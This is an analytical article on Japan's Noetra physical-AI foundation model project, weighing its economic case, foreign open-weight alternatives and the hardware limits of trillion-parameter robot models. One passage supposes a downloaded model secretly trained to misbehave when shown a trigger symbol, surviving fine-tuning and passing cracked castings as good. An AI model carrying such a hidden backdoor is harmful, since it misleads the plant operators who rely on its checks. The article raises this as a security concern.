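
METI is broadly right that Japanese domain-specific models are based on foreign ones, but its own list of GENIAC results includes a 100-billion-parameter model that a Japanese developer built from scratch.

The harm from this dependence is harder to identify. A foreign developer can't recall weights that a company has already downloaded, but it could stop releasing weights for new versions or tighten their licence. Japanese products built on the last free version would then slowly fall behind. NEDO has this risk in mind when it warns that foreign developers' business strategies could shape Japanese AI.

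The state is also backing a second domestic model. The AI Robot Association, whose members include Toyota, NEC, Fujitsu and SB Intuitions, plans to release an open-source trial version of a foundation model for robots around June 2027. The government expects Noetra's model to help developers build such robot models. But Noetra's model for text, images, video and audio isn't due until fiscal 2028, so the association will presumably have to start from something else.

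### Who could pay

METI supports its claim about cost by comparing American and Japanese companies. Tesla spent about $4.5 billion on research and $11.3 billion on equipment in 2024, across all its businesses. Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, raised more than ¥150 billion in September 2025. Mujin, a Japanese company that makes warehouse robots, has raised ¥59.6 billion in total.

Noetra's investors are not startups, however. ¥1 trillion over five years, split evenly among 44 of them, is about ¥4.5 billion a year each, which a company like Hitachi or Sony could afford. SoftBank's parent led an OpenAI funding round worth about six times the entire programme.

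These companies have the money, but little reason to spend it on a model that NEDO will share with their competitors. Each would gain from the model but would rather someone else paid for it. Economists accept this as a standard reason for public funding, and it is a better reason than METI's. But the problem results from METI's own decision to have the model shared. The ministry could have let the investors keep the model and asked them to pay for much more of it.

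### Robots instead of chatbots

Anyone with enough computers can collect text from the web, and American and Chinese companies did so first and on the largest scale, but force readings from a robot's wrist can be collected only where robots work. The government hopes for a cycle in which robots in workplaces produce data, the data improve the models, and the improved models lead to better and cheaper robots in more workplaces. METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, also counts Japan's ageing population, frequent disasters and dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant as advantages, because they give it data on care, rescue and work under high radiation that few other countries can collect.

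Prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio both said in video messages to the July launch that Japan's robotics and manufacturing put it in a good position, though launch guests are usually positive. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, said at the launch that Japan still has trouble competing with the most advanced chatbot models.

In the 2022 figures that METI showed its panel, Japanese companies had 65.9% of the ¥0.8 trillion world market for industrial robots. They had only 11.7% of the ¥2.8 trillion market for service robots, which work outside manufacturing, while American companies had 35.5% and Chinese companies 33.3%. Japan's share of the two markets combined was about 24%. METI says Japan's share of the industrial market has been falling.

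METI also acknowledges that its 2015 and 2019 robot strategies never created enough demand to keep production lines busy, and that it failed to foresee how quickly AI would make multi-purpose robots feasible.

Japan's strength in industrial robots may also yield less useful data than the government hopes. An arm that welds the same seam a million times produces nearly identical recordings. A model learns more from variety, such as castings that slip, parts that don't fit and people who get in the way, and those situations are most common in service work, where Japan is weak. Japan still has a better chance here than in chatbots because it has factories, robot makers and component suppliers to work with, but it doesn't start with a lead in the kind of robot the new models are for.

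### ¥20 trillion and 10 million robots

The government adopted its AI Robotics Strategy in March 2026 and revised it in May. The strategy's two main targets for 2040 are for Japan to win more than 30% of a world market of about ¥60 trillion ($380 billion), a share the government values at about ¥20 trillion, and to have around 10 million AI robots working in the country.

METI took the ¥60 trillion figure from an article by the consulting firm McKinsey, *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?* In January METI presented it as the market for multi-purpose robots, chiefly humanoids but also four-legged robots and wheeled machines with arms. By April METI was calling it the market for physical AI, though an estimate for multi-purpose robots largely leaves out the ordinary factory arms in which Japan leads.

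The 30% share is an ambition. The government wants Japan to stand beside the United States and China as a "third pole", and three equal poles would have about a third each. The ¥20 trillion is 30% of McKinsey's estimate. In 2022, Japan's shares of the two robot markets were together worth less than ¥0.9 trillion.

An earlier summary of the strategy included the ¥20 trillion goal but no target number of robots. The policy package accompanying the strategy links the goal of 10 million robots to targets for 18 fields, from shipbuilding and farming to nursing care and policing. Ten million would be about one robot for every twelve people in Japan. The goal covers all robots in use, regardless of who makes them, so Chinese robots running American models would count.

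Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the audience at the July launch to expect ¥80 trillion of public and private investment by fiscal 2040, but that total includes semiconductors. Asia Times puts the figure for physical AI at ¥10.5 trillion.

### The digital deficit

Supporters of domestic AI often mention Japan's "digital deficit", the gap between what the country pays abroad for digital services and what it earns from them. NEDO leaves the deficit out of its basic plan.

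The deficit was ¥6.7 trillion in 2025, slightly less than the year before, according to *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴* (Kugo, 2026), a study for the Institute for International Monetary Affairs in Tokyo. It had grown markedly in the early 2020s. Professional and management consulting made up ¥2.5 trillion of it, and no model for robots will replace much of that soon. Telecommunications, computer and information services, which include foreign software and cloud computing, made up another ¥2.4 trillion. Japan earned ¥2.2 trillion from selling such services abroad, more than in 2024.

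Payments for AI models are only one part of that second item. If Noetra's model replaced ¥200 billion of foreign services a year, as much as the state would spend on it in an average year, the digital deficit would shrink by 3%. Noetra will also import its chips, which count as goods and so don't appear in the digital deficit. Kugo finds that imports of goods for AI investment already rose in 2025. Japan's overall current account showed a record surplus of ¥32.2 trillion. AI may well widen the digital deficit, but the deficit is a weak reason for this project.

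### Imported fuel

Fuel is a much larger item. Japan spent ¥22.1 trillion on imported mineral fuels in 2025, or 19.5% of its goods imports, according to METI's trade white paper. Noetra's planned 140-megawatt computing centre would use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power, roughly a thousandth of Japan's electricity. The robots and factories that use the models would also need electricity.

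NEDO's argument starts with the small amount of energy a model uses for every multiplication. The developer decides how many parameters take part in each answer and how precisely the computer stores them. A company that adapts the model inherits most of those decisions. NEDO fears that foreign developers will make these decisions to suit their own business and their own country's energy supply, and that Japan, which has little energy of its own, will have to accept the result.

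But foreign developers pay for electricity too, and customers everywhere like cheap models. Robot makers in any country need models that run on a battery. A Japanese company can also shrink a foreign model once it has the weights, either by storing each parameter less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate the large one. Neither method requires a new foundation model, which would itself take a lot of electricity to train.

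The energy argument has some merit, because some early design decisions are hard to undo later. But it is the weakest part of the case, and NEDO had a budgetary reason to make it, since the money comes from the state's energy account. A fair test would be whether Noetra's first model uses less electricity than a free foreign model of similar ability for the same task.

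## The case for building on foreign models instead

The availability of free foreign models is also the main argument against building Noetra's model at all. Few people have made this argument about Noetra by name. The business monthly FACTA attacked the company in *「44社出資」の利害調整／後悔の予感しかない国策AI「ノエトラ」* (2026), predicting in the headline only regret from a national AI project that must reconcile the interests of 44 investors. Most other sceptics write about Japan's AI policy in general. Some would spend the money on applications, some on several smaller teams, and some would leave the largest models to the Americans and Chinese.

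Nikkei Asia reported on 21 November that the project's estimated cost had risen from ¥1 trillion to ¥1.8 trillion, according to the Global Times' *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增* (2026). Memory chips have become more expensive and the yen has weakened. The state pays for both the chips and the research.

### Spending the money on applications

Miho Tanabe, a researcher at the Daiwa Institute of Research, gives the economic reasoning in *AI モデルのコモディティ化は進むのか* (2026). If several companies keep giving away models that come close to the best, a good model becomes a commodity. Companies then compete on which of their own data they add, how they connect the model to stock control and accounts, and how they reorganise work around it. Tanabe thinks Japanese companies could do well at this because they have decades of know-how and records from their own sites. Startups would also gain, since they would no longer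 need to build a foundation model first. Companies whose main strength is developing models, which now include Noetra, would have a harder time.

The model may not be the bottleneck at the gearbox plant. In July, Nvidia introduced Cosmos 3 Edge, an open 4-billion-parameter model for robots. Developers can adapt it to a particular machine in about a day, according to Evertiq (2026). The plant would still need cameras, recordings of its own arm at work, an engineer to connect the model to the arm's controller, and a safety test. At a purely illustrative cost of ¥100 million per plant, the ¥387.3 billion budgeted for Noetra's first year would equip almost 3,900 plants.

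Many Japanese companies already build on foreign models. Nvidia (2026) announced in July that Hitachi, NTT DATA and the oil company ENEOS are building applications on Nemotron, its family of open models. Sakana AI is adding Nemotron to Fugu, a service that picks the best model for each task. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the American researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that companies will increasingly use open models to automate repetitive tasks, and that their success will attract investment in small, specialised models.

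However, low prices have not won open models most users. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that closed models, which customers can only rent, still account for about 80% of use, although they cost six times as much on average and open models reach about 90% of their performance on release. If companies already leave good free models unused, another free model will not change much, but help with installing one might. Factories are a partial exception, because many need a model on site and can't use a rented one.

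Tanabe still wants the state to maintain and strengthen domestic model development, because companies or governments could restrict future releases. People who want to cancel Noetra can use this economic analysis, but Tanabe's policy advice doesn't support their position.

### Several teams instead of one

Open Source Group Japan's *Public Proposal for Building an Open AI Society and Digital Sovereignty* (2025) comes closest to a case for backing several smaller teams, an approach with no obvious advocate among Japan's economists or founders. The proposal is older than Noetra and calls for digital sovereignty built on open-source AI. The group points to the American government's AI Action Plan, which recommends giving universities and startups easier access to computing power, software and data.

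Splitting the money among several teams could raise the chance that at least one succeeds. In a hypothetical case, one consortium with all the money has a 50% chance of producing a useful model, and each of four teams with a quarter of the money has a 25% chance. The chance that all four fail is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 32%, so at least one succeeds 68% of the time. This calculation assumes that the teams fail for unrelated reasons, but four Japanese teams would face the same shortage of chips and the same reluctance of factories to share recordings, so they would often fail together. With only a quarter of the money, each team might also have much less than a 25% chance, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working at once.

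NEDO's reviewers can continue Noetra's project, cut its funding or stop it, but they have no other Japanese team to fund. With two or three rival teams under contract, they could move money to whichever had the best model, and could stop one without admitting that the whole programme had failed.

Small teams can train models from scratch. On 3 April 2026, the National Institute of Informatics, a state research institute, released two language models with about 8.6 billion and 32 billion parameters under an open-source licence. It trained them on 12 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, according to JST's *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus* (2026). The state can also support several developers by being their customer. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial of Japanese-made models in the government's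 AI system.

Those are language models, though, and much smaller than the best free ones. Splitting the money makes most sense for specialised models, where four teams could work on four different machines, and least sense for one large general model, which is what NEDO wanted when it asked for a single bid covering everything. Japan will get some competition anyway, since Sakana AI and the AI Robot Association are both building their own models, with far less public money.

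### Conceding the race

Ikumo Isono and Satoru Kumagai of the Institute of Developing Economies, a research institute under Japan's trade promotion agency, published the clearest version of the third position on 16 April 2026, days after the first reports of Noetra's founding. *日本と ASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型 AI協力の枠組み* (磯野 and 熊谷, 2026) argues that Japan's research budgets and staff are too thinly spread to produce a foundation model equal to the American and Chinese ones, and that Japan should lead in building AI's "conscience" rather than its "brain". Isono and Kumagai praise the National Institute of Informatics' new models as high-quality models for Japanese, but not as competitors on the world market.

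They don't mention Noetra, but one of their proposals concerns physical AI. They want Japan to develop an external safety layer for robots and vehicles and make it an international standard. At the gearbox plant, this could be a separate controller between the model and the arm. When the model sends a movement command, the controller checks the speed, force and path against fixed limits before the motors turn. It works the same way whether the model is Japanese, American or Chinese. Japan is strong in industrial robots, safety engineering and quality control, and it could use these strengths without building a trillion-yen model.

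The government partly agrees with critics about the race to build general models. According to Asia Times, Noetra doesn't aim to compete with OpenAI or other makers of advanced general models. Japan's lag in chatbots therefore doesn't determine whether it should build a model for machines.

Noetra's timetable begins with a model for language and reasoning, the area where foreign companies are furthest ahead and free models are best. Noetra could instead download a language model, start immediately on images, sound and physical space, and use the computing power it saves for that work. This is a stronger objection than the call to cancel the project, because the alternative would keep everything in the plan that is specific to Japan.

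### A moving target

The open-weight models that METI wants Noetra to match first have not stood still since the company's launch.

| Date | Free foreign models | Noetra |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot AI of China announces Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters | Launches in Tokyo |
| 27 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3's weights | |
| 31 July | DeepSeek releases the low-cost DeepSeek-V4-Flash | |
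| 12 August | Alibaba releases the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model | |
| Late August | | Contract with NEDO due |
| 4 November | Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | |
| 1 December | Amazon releases the weights of Ergo | |
| End of March 2027 | | First model due under METI's targets |

Tanabe lists the summer releases, the last two of which come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The paper measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone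 releases a better open-weight model.

The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best free and closed models in 2026 at four months. If that holds, the best free model at the end of March 2027 will be about as good as the best closed model of late November 2026, which was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. To match that free model with its first release, Noetra would need to catch up with today's world leader in under four months. To stay level after that, it would have to improve as fast as the leaders.

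These estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models may therefore be somewhat weaker than their public scores suggest, which would give Noetra more time.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI. At that rate, it would fall about sixfold between Noetra's launch and the end of March 2027. A Japanese model that matched last summer's free models in both quality and running cost would then cost about six times the going rate for that quality. The decline slows to just under fivefold a year once a level of performance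 is two years old. These figures cover only the cost of using models, not training them.

METI's target is flexible because it refers to the models that companies commonly use, and most companies don't replace a tested model whenever a better one appears. They may also prefer smaller models. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, which is a lot of memory for a factory task involving a crate of castings. If METI picks a year-old model of moderate size as the benchmark, Noetra could well match it in March, but a plant would have little reason to switch.

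Late starters also have some advantages. Moonshot, DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods, and Tanabe notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses DeepSeek's technique for processing long texts with less computation. Noetra's engineers can read the same reports, but they won't find everything in them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with its full data recipe.

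The moving-target argument is therefore strong against the language and reasoning model but weaker against a model for machines, because tests of mathematics and coding provide little evidence of whether a robot can pull one casting from under another.

### Why the robot makers joined both sides

Foreign companies are also giving away models for robots and other machines. In an announcement dated 15 July, the day before Noetra's launch, Nvidia (2026) named Fanuc, Yaskawa Electric, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and other Japanese companies that "intend to join" its Cosmos Coalition. The coalition is meant to help build open models for physical AI around Cosmos, Nvidia's family of world models. Nvidia also offers GR00T, an open model for controlling robots.

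The Next Web's *Nvidia signs up Japan’s robotics establishment for its open world models* lists 22 companies. At least ten of them also have a stake in Noetra: its founders SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda (through its research subsidiary), along with Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. The AI Robot Association is also on the list, so it may build its own robot model on Cosmos, though that is a guess.

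Some accounts make these plans sound firmer than they were. IDC (2026) writes that the robot makers "committed" to Nvidia's open models, but Nvidia wrote only that they intended to join. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Fujitsu is already building a shared control platform with Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, while Nvidia says Fujitsu is exploring one. According to Quartz (2026), the companies' chief executives expected a first phase within the year but promised no joint venture and gave no timetable for wider use.

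SiliconANGLE reports that Enactic, a robotics company, is training GR00T further for its own purposes, and that SoftBank is building a development platform for physical AI on Cosmos and Nvidia's simulators. SoftBank is therefore building a product on a foreign model while also helping to create a Japanese alternative.

A robot maker that wants to test a model this winter can use Nvidia's, since Noetra has not released one yet, and it may use both later. Nvidia said in its announcement about Noetra that it expects Japanese developers to receive Noetra's weights alongside Nemotron, Cosmos and GR00T. A company could use Noetra's model to interpret a foreman's instructions and Nvidia's to move the robot's arm. Having a second model would also give a robot maker more bargaining power if Nvidia ever starts charging for its own. Nvidia has little reason to object, since it sells the chips for both.

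Investing in Noetra was also cheap. The 44 investors have put in about ¥1 billion between them, according to the Global Times, or an average of roughly ¥23 million ($140,000) each. Investments that small are weak evidence of faith in Noetra, just as the investors' stated intention to join Nvidia's coalition is weak evidence of loyalty to Nvidia. The number of their best engineers they assign to each would be better evidence.

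### What a downloaded model protects against

Supporters of Noetra can reply that free models may not stay free. Moonshot had practical reasons to release Kimi K3's weights. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot lacked computing power and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the announcement, and that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. If Moonshot had enough chips, it might prefer to keep the customers. Governments could also intervene. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against one, but another government or incident could change that.

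None of this affects a model the gearbox plant has already copied, because a stricter licence for the next version doesn't normally change the terms of the old one. The plant should still read those terms before it builds a production line around the model, since some licences restrict certain uses or end if the user breaks a condition. But under a permissive, irrevocable licence, it can run and adapt the model indefinitely.

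If free releases ended, the plant could lose access to future versions. That may not matter much, because its job of lifting castings doesn't get harder each year. A robot maker competing with Chinese companies has more to lose. Even so, Noetra would help only if its own model were better than the last foreign one Japan had downloaded. A sensible first precaution against a sudden end to free releases is therefore to archive the best models, which takes a few hard drives.

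A download gives much less protection against hidden faults. The plant can read every weight in the file without knowing what most of them do. Without the data recipe, it also can't check what the developer trained the model on. If someone had trained the model to behave badly when shown a particular symbol, further training on pictures of castings might not remove that behaviour, and ordinary tests would miss it unless they included the symbol.

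This reply is valid, but it applies to Japanese models too. Noetra's engineers will know what data they used, but the plant can find out only if Noetra or NEDO lets it look. An expert on the security of Chinese models took a similar view in ITmedia's *「どの国のモデルか」は本質ではない* ("Which country's model it is isn't the essential point", 2026). The separate safety controller that 磯野 and 熊谷 propose would limit the damage the arm could do under any model, but it couldn't stop a model from passing cracked castings as good.

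The reply about skills is the hardest to dismiss. A team that adapts a finished model learns to collect recordings, train on them and test the result, but not how to choose trillions of words and images, decide the model's basic design, or keep a training run going for weeks when chips fail. If foreign releases stopped, only people with experience of that work could develop the last free model much further.

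Engineers can gain experience in training models without having to beat Kimi. The National Institute of Informatics gained some with a 32-billion-parameter model, and Noetra could gain more by training medium-sized models from scratch while using a downloaded one for its first products. Whether that would be enough depends on how much training differs at the largest scale, and on whether the engineers stay in Japan afterwards. Many of Noetra's engineers are on loan and will eventually take their skills back to the companies that lent them.

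## Whether controlling machines needs a trillion-parameter model

Most models that control robot arms today have between two and ten billion parameters. The trillion-parameter figure in headlines about Noetra is 100 to 500 times as large, and the company's published contract terms do not require a model of that size. Whether such a large model makes sense depends on the job, because a model that controls an arm has to finish its calculation within milliseconds, while one that helps train other models can take hours.

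### From camera image to movement

Developers of AI robots mostly use *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images, an instruction in words and the current position of the robot's joints, and produces movements. π0, from the American startup Physical Intelligence, is a typical VLA. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes it in enough detail to follow it through one decision.

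Suppose a two-armed robot at the gearbox plant gets the instruction "take the top casting out of the crate". Three cameras each take a 224-by-224-pixel image. A vision encoder with 400 million parameters cuts each image into small squares and turns them into 256 tokens per image, which are lists of numbers that represent parts of the picture. The instruction adds about 32 more tokens. A language model with 2 billion parameters processes all of these tokens together, about 800 in total, and links the word "casting" to the parts of the images that show one.

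The last component, the action head, has 300 million parameters. It outputs 50 future movement commands at once, called a *chunk*. Each command has 14 numbers for the joints of the two arms.

Many VLAs do this with a method called flow matching. During training, the computer mixes a recorded movement with random noise and trains the action head to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. If the recording has a joint turning 10 degrees and the random value is 2, the correct prediction is +8. On the robot there is no recording, so the action head starts from random numbers and shifts them in the direction it predicts, over several small steps (ten in π0). With four steps and perfect predictions, 2 would become 4, 6, 8 and then 10.

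Older VLAs generated numbers one at a time, as a chatbot generates words, so a chunk of 50 commands takes 700 runs through the model. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this would take a fast data-centre chip 328 milliseconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for π0's method.

*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robustness test for robot models, describes how planning commands in chunks makes a robot arm act on old images. At 20 commands a second, the motors get a new command every 50 milliseconds, but a model that plans eight commands at a time takes in new images only every 400 milliseconds. If a casting slides just after the cameras have taken their pictures, the gripper may miss it. When the researchers slowed the commands to five a second, acting on old images accounted for about 78% of one model's lost performance.

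### A slow planner and a fast controller

Some developers avoid part of this problem by running two models of different sizes. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes several such systems, including Helix, which Figure AI uses in its humanoid robots. Helix has a 7-billion-parameter model that interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. This model passes a single list of numbers to an 80-million-parameter controller, which runs 200 times a second. At the crate, the large model would select the casting and the small one would keep correcting the grip.

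Planners and controllers typically run at lower rates than Helix's. *UniFS* (2026) puts the planner at one to five times a second and the controller at 20 to 50, while *NebulaVLA* (2026) runs its two parts at about 10 and 20 times a second. Running the planner too rarely leaves the controller following outdated guidance, but running it often means the split saves little computing. Developers also tend to train the two parts separately, so they don't use movement errors to improve the planner. *Leap-VLA* instead divides a single model into a slow half and a fast half, and gives the fast half the age of the information it is using.

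This arrangement leaves some room for a large model. A planner that only has to choose the next casting could take a second to do so, provided a small, fast system controls the fingers.

### Predicting what happens next

A vision-language-action (VLA) model can learn to copy good movements without predicting their results. A world model predicts those results, and it can learn a lot from ordinary video.

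*World action models* combine the two. DreamZero, the system in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), generates a short video of what should happen next and the movements needed to bring it about. Generating video is slow, so even after being made 38 times faster, DreamZero makes only seven predictions a second. At the original speed, each took more than five seconds. *ZimaBlue* (2026) also uses the slow-and-fast split. Its 5-billion-parameter world model predicts the scene, and a controller a tenth of that size combines the model's intermediate results with the newest camera image.

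A world model used away from the robot has no such deadline. An engineer could leave it running overnight to produce a thousand videos of castings sliding down a heap. This offline use is closer to what the government wants from Noetra.

### One trillion parameters on a robot's computer

For every pass through a model, the computer has to fetch the weights from its memory. Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026), in *Characterizing VLA Models*, give the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a current computer for robots, as 273 gigabytes a second. One trillion parameters at one byte each fill 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. The shortest possible time for one pass is therefore:

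1,000 ÷ 273 ≈ 3.7 seconds

A robot arm that takes 50 commands a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds, so it would need 183 commands in the time Thor takes to read a trillion-parameter model once. A 3-billion-parameter model fills 3 gigabytes, which Thor can read in 11 milliseconds. Thor can read at most about 5.5 billion parameters in 20 milliseconds. It also has only 128 gigabytes of memory, about an eighth of what a trillion-parameter model would need.

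Real programs are slower than this. On a desktop graphics card, a carefully tuned version of π0 reached 73% to 83% of the speed that Jiang and colleagues had calculated. The action head also has to run several times for each chunk. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, at two bytes per parameter, Thor could produce at most 19 chunks a second with π0 and about two with a version enlarged to 16.7 billion parameters. According to *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), π0's successor π0.5 approaches or exceeds the limit of the older, weaker Jetson Orin at just five decisions a second.

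Vishwanathan and colleagues tested MolmoAct, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, on both computers. MolmoAct writes out its reasoning before it moves, and it ran 200 to 300 times too slowly to make ten decisions a second, which works out at 20 to 30 seconds per decision. Thor has five times Orin's computing power but ran the model only 1.4 times as fast, close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) also traces the delay in generating actions to memory bandwidth, though other stages depend more on software or the CPU. A chip that adds only computing power would therefore help less than a robot maker might expect.

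Many of the largest models are *mixtures of experts*, which do less arithmetic than their size suggests. The developer divides most of the parameters into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 30 billion parameters per token would do about 3% of the arithmetic of one that uses them all. Thor would have to read only 30 gigabytes for a single token, but that would still take 110 milliseconds, or more than five control steps. The other 970 billion parameters would also have to be quickly accessible, because the next token may need them.

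The saving shrinks further when a model takes in whole images. Suppose the router picks 8 of 256 experts at random for each token. After one token, the computer has read about 3% of the experts. After π0's 800 tokens, the chance that a given expert is still unused is (1 − 8/256)⁸⁰⁰, or about one in a hundred billion. Real routers don't choose at random, so some experts would stay idle. But a mixture of experts mainly saves arithmetic, while Thor's bottleneck is reading the weights.

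A trillion-parameter model could in principle steer a robot arm from a server in the plant, if the plant were willing to buy the hardware. Jiang and colleagues list Nvidia's B100, a data-centre chip, with 192 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second. Six of them could hold the trillion parameters. If each read its share at the same time, one pass through the model would take about 21 milliseconds, not counting traffic between the chips. The connection to the robot adds a fraction of a millisecond by cable, or about three milliseconds over good Wi-Fi.

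In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected a 552-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from DeepSeek to an action head and ran it on four Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. Instead of generating text, the system runs only the first half of the DeepSeek model's language layers, once per chunk of actions, and passes the result to the action head. Producing a chunk took 216 milliseconds in simulation, less than twice as long as with a 2-billion-parameter model on one chip.

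| Model | Parameters | Computer | Runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, controller | 80 million | On the robot | 200 |
| Helix, planner | 7 billion | On the robot | 7 to 9 |
| π0 | 2.7 billion | Jetson Thor | 19 (calculated) |
| π0, enlarged | 16.7 billion | Jetson Thor | 2.1 (calculated) |
| π0, enlarged further | 81.3 billion | One B100 | 9.6 (calculated) |
| ScaleVLA | 552 billion | Four H200s | 4.6 |
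| A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters | 1 trillion | Jetson Thor, if it had the memory | 0.27 (calculated) |

*Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a model for robot hands that runs in a 100-millisecond loop. By the same division, Thor would need 183 milliseconds to read its 50 billion parameters once at one byte each, so the startup must be using a bigger computer, a mixture of experts or more compact storage.

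### The large model as teacher

Under NEDO's basic plan, Noetra's model is to supply other developers with synthetic data and a base to build on. The government doesn't expect it to control a robot arm itself. At a joint briefing in February, METI and NEDO presented a separate GENIAC grant scheme for models that control hardware directly. The scheme had about ¥20 billion for cars, drones and ships, and a call for proposals on factory and humanoid robots was to follow. Companies that take the grants must share their results with Noetra's programme.

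The best argument for a very large model is that it can teach a smaller, faster one. The teacher model can take 3.7 seconds to process a photograph of a crate because the student model that learns from it runs in 11 milliseconds.

In *distillation*, the direct way to teach a small model, engineers train it to imitate the output of a large one. Suppose a photograph shows three castings, and a human labeller marks casting A as the one to lift. A large model might give A 70%, B 25% and C 5%. Unlike the label, these percentages also show that B would do and C is a bad idea. Training moves the small model's percentages towards those of the large one. A common measure of the gap is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all options, where p is the large model's probability and q the small model's. The gap is zero if the two match exactly, and about 0.23 if the small model gives A 90%, and B and C 5% each.

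Preferred Networks, whose chief executive leads Noetra's model work, cut a 31-billion-parameter language model to 8 billion parameters by removing parts of it, then trained the smaller model with the original as its teacher. According to NEDO's summary of the project, the result was more accurate than the company's other small models. But a model trained this way usually picks up its teacher's mistakes too, and a teacher that has never had force readings can't teach it how the forces change when a casting slips.

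A large model can also prepare training material. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects with hand-held grippers, but no descriptions of what they were doing. A 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba wrote the descriptions in about two weeks. One person working full-time would have needed around 50 years just to watch the recordings. Xiaomi then trained robot models with at most 10.5 billion parameters on the recordings and their descriptions.

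Xiaomi's arrangement is very close to the one in NEDO's plan, except that anyone can download its teacher model, which is less than a thirtieth the size of the trillion-parameter model in headlines about Noetra. A bigger teacher might have written better descriptions, but Xiaomi evidently got good results without one.

Generating new scenes is harder than describing recorded ones. A world model could start from one photograph of the crate and generate hundreds of videos with different lighting and slips. If castings slide too easily in those videos, or sink slightly into each other, the small model will learn the wrong physics. Engineers can find such errors only by comparing the videos with real castings, so synthetic data reduces the need for real recordings but doesn't eliminate it. A larger model may well help more with generating scenes than with labelling, though the Xiaomi result doesn't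 test that.

A large model could also be the planner, giving written commands to a smaller robot model. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested three sizes of Google's Gemini (Lite, Flash and Pro) in this role. Success rose a great deal when the planner reasoned before answering. When all three did so, their size made hardly any difference, even though Pro does better than the others on ordinary tests of image understanding. Yu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle objects without a trained robot model, but it is slow and expensive because it has to reason about each move.

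METI has another way to find students for Noetra's model. The GENIAC grant conditions let METI and NEDO tell a company which base model to use and which model should generate its synthetic data. They could later steer grant winners towards Noetra, which would count towards METI's 80% target.

### More parameters or more recordings

Researchers have rarely tested the effect of size on its own. According to *VLM4VLA* (2026), most have worked on the part that produces the movements and neglected the effect of the vision-language model behind it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes controlled studies as rare. It cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers by Sartor and Thompson, who found that robot performance generally follows a power law in data, model size and computing. This means that each doubling of one of these cuts the error by about the same percentage, so every further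 improvement requires a larger increase than the last.

In one of the clearer experiments, Xiaomi had robots put away shoes, pack a bag, and tidy a table and a sofa in rooms they had never been in. With a 5.1-billion-parameter model, the robots succeeded 26% of the time when its early training included no recorded movement, 53% with 2,500 hours of it, and 75% with 20,000 hours. When Xiaomi kept the 20,000 hours and changed the model's size, success was 61% with 2.6 billion parameters, 75% with 5.1 billion, and 79% with 10.5 billion.

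The last doubling of model size added four points, and the last doubling of the data added six. Xiaomi's researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck at this scale. The small differences need some caution because the number of trials was probably low. The three models scored 58%, 75% and 92% on the shoe task, which matches 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. On the sofa task, the largest model did slightly worse than the middle one.

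The best model size also depends on the amount of data. *Physical AI* cites a blog post by the startup Generalist AI, which trained models on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation. Models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. In a self-driving study that the survey also cites, the best use of extra computing was to increase the model's size 1.5 times as fast as the data. Both results suggest that a company with a very large collection of recordings should build bigger models than today's, though neither result comes near a trillion parameters.

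*ScaleVLA* is the most relevant experiment for Noetra because it tests much larger models than the others. Yu and colleagues kept the action head, its starting values and the robot demonstrations the same, and varied only the vision-language model, from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. They froze that model, so only the action head learned from the demonstrations.

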